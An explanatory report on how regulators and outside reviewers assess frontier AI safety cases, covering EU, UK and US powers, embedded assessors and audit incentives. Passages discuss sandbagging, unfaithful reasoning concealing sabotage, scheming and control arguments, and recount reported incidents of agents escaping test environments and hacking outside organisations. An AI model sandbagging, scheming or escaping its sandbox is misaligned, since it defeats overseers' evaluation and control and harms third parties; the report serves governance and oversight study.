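# How regulators evaluate developers' model explanations and safety cases

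## What safety cases and model explanations are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have been trying to do the same for AI. The developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as releasing a model to the public. A reviewer then looks for faults in it, and a board or a regulator decides.

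Besides safety cases, reviewers receive risk reports and model explanations. In a risk report, a developer sets out a model's risks and safeguards. The version in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is called a Model Report. A model explanation is a developer's account of why a model gives its outputs, and it can range from the reasons for one decision to findings about the model's internal workings.

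A safety case differs from a risk report in its burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presumes a system unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise, and does not count a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices as a safety case. An honest risk report could lead every reader to conclude that the risk is too high, but a safety case that did so would have failed. Some in the field take this as a reason to avoid safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum post *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects "bad epistemic effects on researchers" who set out to argue that a model is safe. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the same writers would be any franker about extreme dangers if they called the document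 a "risk report".

### A small example

The top-level claim of a safety case defines "safe enough." Developers divide it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough to test. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and arguments give the reasons those claims establish the higher ones. Assumptions are the conditions under which the arguments hold.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for computer attacks. The template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025). It is an "inability" argument, which holds that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A simplified version of one branch follows.

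1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model does not enable a technical novice to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. On a set of test tasks that stand in for such attacks, the model did not score above the apprentice's level.
4. Evidence: the test results, with records of how the testers ran the tests.

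The step from 1 to 2 is a decomposition, in which the developer splits a broad claim into parts. It holds only if the list of parts is complete. Nobody can list every possible attack, so under the template, developers look for the easiest ones, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The step from 2 to 3 is a substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. The tests here are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer assumes that these exercises resemble real attacks closely enough. Each assumption appears in the template as a "side-claim" attached to its step, and needs its own support. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. With different test tasks,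 the same structure would work for the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

The developer has to state separately how much risk is acceptable and how long the safety case stays valid. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They also allowed a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case. Goemans and colleagues declined to give a number because nobody can yet measure frontier AI risk reliably enough to compare it with one. Their choice seems sounder for now, because a score on a hacking exercise can't be converted into an annual probability of deaths.

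An inability argument also works only until models become too capable. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary of the same work, recommends it for models of low capability and warns that confidence should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, it matters much more whether the tests represent the real skill, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging (performing below its real ability).

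### From nuclear plants to AI training runs

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a move away from regulation by compliance. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would show how it had met them. This suited industries that changed faster than regulators could rewrite the rules. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

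The track record of safety cases is weaker than their wide use suggests. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence". Buhl and colleagues also find little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

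In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They named four kinds of argument, which they expected developers to need roughly in this order as models grow stronger:

- inability: the system cannot do the harm in any realistic setting;
- control: it cannot do the harm given the restrictions and monitoring around it;
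- trustworthiness: it could do the harm but reliably will not;
- deference: credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

That August AISI announced a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any then in existence. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their safety policies. The paper by Buhl and colleagues followed in October, and the one by Goemans and colleagues in November. In February 2025 Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the institute, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe.

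The 2024 proposals dealt mainly with release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied the idea to training itself. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

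The Chinese financial journalist 卜 described the procedure in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the argument. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, and all the vetoes belong to its own executives. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a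 model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

### The dispute over the borrowed term

Some researchers dispute whether these documents should be called safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. The three work at the University of York, which has a long-standing research community in safety assurance. They start from the fact that Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both recommend safety cases partly because other safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power, use them. That is a reason for AI developers to write safety cases only if those industries' techniques carry over to AI.

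Their main criticism is that the AI proposals start the safety case too late. In the older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is one check among many. The AI proposals mostly start from a finished model and infer that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. This seems a fair description of the 2024 work. Clymer and colleagues state that they focus on deployment decisions, and the cyber example above contains nothing about how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's guidelines, which came six months after the York paper, partly address the criticism by calling for checks on training data and training environments.

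The more specific criticisms vary in strength. Feakins and colleagues think that turning safety cases into "hard standards", as Clymer and colleagues recommended, defeats the purpose of a flexible, goal-based method. But Clymer and colleagues recommended this only "where appropriate" and also called for soft guidelines, so the two positions are close. They also wanted evaluators to read "risk cases", arguments that the system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history does not show that a reviewer of an AI model would learn nothing from a risk case.

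Their objection to the cyber template is better. The template includes the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel kinds of cyberattack, and places evidence directly beneath it with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the case if one appears, and can respond effectively. All of this could be true even if the model makes novel attacks possible. It would show that the developer is likely to notice such attacks, but an argument would still have to explain why noticing them after they appear is soon enough.

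Other critics doubt that borrowing more faithfully from safety engineering would help. Long (2026), who is part of the same York community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers' methods immediately run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to a highly capable AI system. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying its operating environment, and they usually consider harm from intended use, not deliberate misuse. But the risks that worry AI developers most are adversarial, with a hostile user or the model itself working against the safeguards. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that companies would carry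 on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

These objections are compatible with the York paper's. A developer could adopt every technique Feakins and colleagues recommend and still lack the science to support the central claim.

AI safety cases also differ from those in older industries in how well they show that their writers understand the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence of that understanding. Time pressure and AI-generated text weaken the inference, because a coherent case may now exist without anyone who understands it.

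### Explanations as evidence

A reviewer might look for such understanding in model explanations, which come in several kinds. The simplest gives the reasons for one decision, for example that a bank's model refused a loan because the applicant had missed payments. A summary of input importance estimates how much each input, such as income or postcode, affects the results across many decisions. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can submit that text. Finally, interpretability researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or that change the model's behaviour when altered.

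These explanations support different claims. The reasons for one refusal may help the applicant contest it, but a safety reviewer can learn little from them about the next million decisions. Importance summaries suit models with a fixed list of named inputs better than models that accept any text. The proposals for frontier models therefore rely on written reasoning and on internals. Clymer and colleagues list both as possible grounds for control arguments and for trustworthiness arguments. They judged sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and how well each would extend to more powerful systems. None earned full marks, but they placed written reasoning among the three most promising.

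Suppose a developer claims that its coding model will not deliberately sabotage the software it writes. As evidence, it submits the model's written reasoning from thousands of test tasks, and none of that reasoning contains a plan for sabotage. As in the cyber example, the argument relies on a substitution, treating the absence of a written plan as the absence of any plan. This assumes that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the text matches what actually drives the model's output. If it is not faithful, the record gives almost no support to the developer's claim, however many tasks it covers.

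Findings about a model's internals need the same kind of backing. In AISI's 2024 outline, interpretability can be used to detect misalignment and also to remove it. If it is used only for detection, a red team (people who try to defeat a safety measure) or some other source of evidence must show that the detector is accurate.

### Regulators, institutes and private reviewers

How much a reviewer's objection matters depends on who the reviewer is. A regulator, such as the European Commission under the EU's AI Act, is a public body with legal powers over the developer. It can be both reviewer and decision-maker.

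AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models in partnership with the companies that build them and has no legal power to stop a release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI's findings can persuade a company or inform a later standard, but the company decides whether to release its model.

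Private reviewers include audit firms, non-profit groups and academics. Barrett, for example, led an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. These reviewers see what the developer publishes or agrees to show them, and their verdict is binding only if a contract, a company policy or a law makes it so. The scheme that Westover criticises would make it binding. Under that scheme, if third-party auditors found a case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

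## What regulators can demand, and who does the reviewing

Of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, only the EU has a law that lets a regulator demand access to a frontier model and have it taken off the market. The UK relies on voluntary access and the US federal government on voluntary pledges, while California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish and file certain documents.

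### The EU's legal powers

The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers of the most advanced, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

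Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to judge whether it is complying. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company that overstates its safety case in a document it publishes by choice may lose some reputation, but it can be fined if it makes the same overstatement in reply to an Article 91 request.

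Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation, and can request access through the model's programming interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the intermediate versions saved during training, so a reviewer who needed those would have to rely on the general wording.

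Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For that measure, it needs people who can test a frontier model or oversee others who do, because reading the developer's documents is not enough. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

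All of these are "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing one.

### The Model Report

The EU's Code of Practice specifies what a written risk assessment should look like, which the Act leaves open. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act, and they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. It has the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way.

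Signatories file two documents. The Framework describes the company's general method, including when it evaluates models, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. The Model Report applies that method to one model. Under Commitment 7 of the Code, it has to contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how the company intends it to behave;
- the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
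- the results of its risk analysis and tests, with random samples of test inputs and outputs, and a description of the safeguards;
- any reports by independent external evaluators, or a justification for not having used one;
- any important changes in the wider risk landscape that the company has learned of.

The company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable are close to a safety case. But the company also writes the acceptance criteria, which the Code requires it to justify, and the company decides whether the model meets them.

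A company can release a model without waiting for approval. It must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first files an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office might therefore have only a week to read the general method before a company's first release under the Code, and no time to read the argument about the particular model. Any objection is likely to come after the public has access. If anyone can download the model's weights, a recall would not retrieve the copies people already have.

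The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as short as two days when critical infrastructure is affected. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these deadlines did not cover the kind of incident OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, which involved a German wiki. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events.

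### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first live case. OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

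Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the two companies. The requests cover external evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

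By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. The argument for the Commission is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during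 internal research.

Neither reading is obviously wrong. The exemption looks strongest for a model the company never releases. It looks weaker for one the company was already selling or later sold, because the company then had a duty to assess that model's risks. The Code tells signatories to assess risk along the "entire model lifecycle", which supports the Commission's reading, but a voluntary code cannot widen the law it interprets. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the training stage that OpenAI's September guidelines address, and no regulator could insist on seeing that kind of safety case until the model was on sale.

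### Voluntary access in the UK

The AI Security Institute depends on developers to offer it models to test, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it the new Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

A fuller explanation appeared two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before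 partners received the models. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to widen access.

The institute, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded body of its kind, has assumed since 2023 that developers would find its testing useful enough to keep inviting it. That had worked well, but the September dispute showed that even a willing developer may not be free to share a model. The EU could face the same problem. Article 92 gives the Commission a right to access, but a company might have to choose between paying a European fine and displeasing its own government.

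### Pledges in Washington, filing duties in the states

US federal policy rests on an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Congress was at an impasse over legislation, which Trump opposed. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds pressed the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

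The accord had no dates until December. Each company is now to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

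In August, the government also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not tell at that point what a model had to pass. Although review is voluntary, the government has some power over releases. Earlier in the year, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg.

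California and New York impose stronger document requirements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, later amended; due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
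| Published documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and reports on a similar model |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

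California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general can act against a dishonest report. The law does not require official approval before a release, and it gives the state no power to test models comparable to the European Commission's.

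Companies can meet several of these duties with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California's act and also addresses the EU Code. This saves work, and reviewers in California and the EU probably start from much the same account of the company's methods. The AI Office can then ask for the evidence behind that account.

### The case for government reviewers

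Regulators need competent people to exercise their powers, and governments disagree about who those people should be. The strongest argument for government staff is that they do not depend on the developer for their next contract. They can also hold security clearances, which matters when a test result might show how to build a weapon.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar view by comparing audits in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, they judge the evidence and help collect it. The paper recommends that governments be directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that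 need access to a model's internals. It recommends leaving most audits of governance and security, and tests that don't need such access, to private firms under public oversight. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows how existing regimes divide the work but did not measure whether the public ones catch more faults.

Staffing this work is difficult. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They pointed to the UK institute, which recruited people from leading developers by hiring quickly and paying far more than normal government salaries.

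The US government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lacks such support. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some observers think this could bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. A publicly funded reviewer is independent of the developer, but it still answers to the government, even when the government wants the developer to succeed.

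### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars and legislators want the government to set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this a regulatory market. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

The best argument for licensed verifiers is that they can adapt quickly. Detailed tests that a legislature writes in 2026 will probably be out of date in 2027. Private verifiers can hire at market salaries, work closely with the technology and revise their methods as new kinds of model appear. Competition should reward better methods, and the government can withdraw a verifier's licence if it does poor work.

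AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* surveys attempts to write outside review of AI developers into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, but the bill failed. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not shield it completely.

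In most of these schemes the developer chooses the verifier and pays it. A verifier that fails a client's model may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, so competition can lower standards as easily as raise them. AI Frontiers therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect carefully.

Insurance would probably work better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to care how far a disaster's losses exceed that limit. It would also have to price events with no past claims. For catastrophic risks, someone would still have to judge the developer's argument on its merits.

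Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest, with no licensing to restrain it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from an accreditation rule.

### Assessors inside the developer

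An embedded assessor works inside the developer on behalf of an outside organisation, with access to some of the developer's internal systems. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that outsiders have mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst failures could occur in that period. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and nobody can learn about these by prompting a finished model. Apollo argues that final-version testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

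This seems right as an argument about evidence, but whether embedded assessors are also independent depends on the terms they accept. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its priorities for assessors later that month and asked for time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and set out protocols for scope, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The conflict rules include disclosures and cooling-off periods.

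The four have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that is to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Its findings may well make the models safer, but helping a developer fix a model is different from judging the developer's claims.

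Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' unedited written reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

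OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce further access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. It can also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This may be the most useful right in the agreement, because readers who know that OpenAI withheld a set of records can give less weight to a reassuring conclusion that depends on them.

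The publication rules are harder to defend. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. The Safety and Security Committee receives those findings unredacted and can act on them, but the public and other developers will not learn of them from Transluce. A regulator might obtain them through an Article 91 request, which would seem to cover OpenAI's copy of a report if it bears on compliance with the AI Act, subject to the research exemption.

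Apollo's terms differ somewhat. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees who are not on an approved list may contact the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

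Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This answer is reasonable for a pilot, but an employee with doubts about a safety case is unlikely to raise them with an assessor if the company has to join the conversation.

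Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was blunter, saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). With such narrow access, Apollo may be unable to say whether the models would act against their users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

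### Who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of AI audits, which could help settle the arguments about conflicts of interest. The closest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme that began with a court order has required many polluting plants there to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

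Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 in a treatment group. The others kept the old system. For the treatment group, the experiment made several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
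- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent teams returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems during the experiment also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was not mainly a shortage of skill. Average pollution from plants in the treatment group fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

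The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every treated plant received the whole package. Random assignment and repeat measurements might each have achieved little without the other. A government that copied only the cheapest element might not get the same result.

AI auditors who want to be hired again have the same incentive to please their clients. Six AI companies are to commission audits by 31 December, and each picks and pays its own auditor, as factories did under the old Gujarat system. Transluce removes part of the problem by refusing payment, but OpenAI still chose Transluce, approves its staff and will decide whether to invite it back. Having a central fund pay reviewers and an independent body appoint them would be closer to the treatment tested in Gujarat. Both the EU's power to appoint experts and the American licensing schemes could accommodate this arrangement.

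Repeat measurements are harder to use for safety cases than for chimney emissions, where a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A reviewer of a safety case judges an argument, and two honest, careful experts may disagree. Repeat checks would work where the review resembles measurement, such as when a reviewer reruns the developer's test and compares the scores. To check the judgement itself, an overseer could give reviewers cases with deliberately planted flaws and count how many they find.

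Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had an established audit market and hundreds of plants, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organisations can assess them. Many qualified people have worked for one of those companies, and each developer will want to vet anyone who sees its code, so an appointing body might have only three or four auditors to choose from.

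The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator that received the reports could order a plant to close. The European Commission could in principle fill that role for AI. Under the White House accord, an unfavourable audit goes to the company that paid for it and perhaps to its board, and the company decides how to respond.

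## Checking the scope and logic of a safety case

A reviewer has to establish what a developer is claiming before judging whether the evidence supports it. Accurate test results help little if the system tested differs from the one people will use. In April 2026, a private team led by Stephen Barrett published a detailed example of such a review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims).

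Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Their recommendations amount to a procedure with seven steps:

1. Find out which decision the safety case supports.
2. Pin down the claimed property, the system, its setting and how long the claim lasts.
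3. Draw up routes to harm independently, then compare them with the developer's.
4. Set the rigour required by the severity of the possible harm.
5. Check each inference.
6. List the defeaters.
7. Build counter-cases.

The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its users draw the safety case in claims-argument-evidence (CAE) notation, where every step between a claim and its support needs an explicit argument, with a side-claim to justify it. An assessor checks that the steps follow, searches for defeaters, and then judges how much doubt remains. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

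### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, alongside the tests it relies on. It has two branches.

In one branch, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, which involves knowing, using, and seeking out facts about itself and its surroundings. The other is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, and that AI agents will work under comparable oversight.

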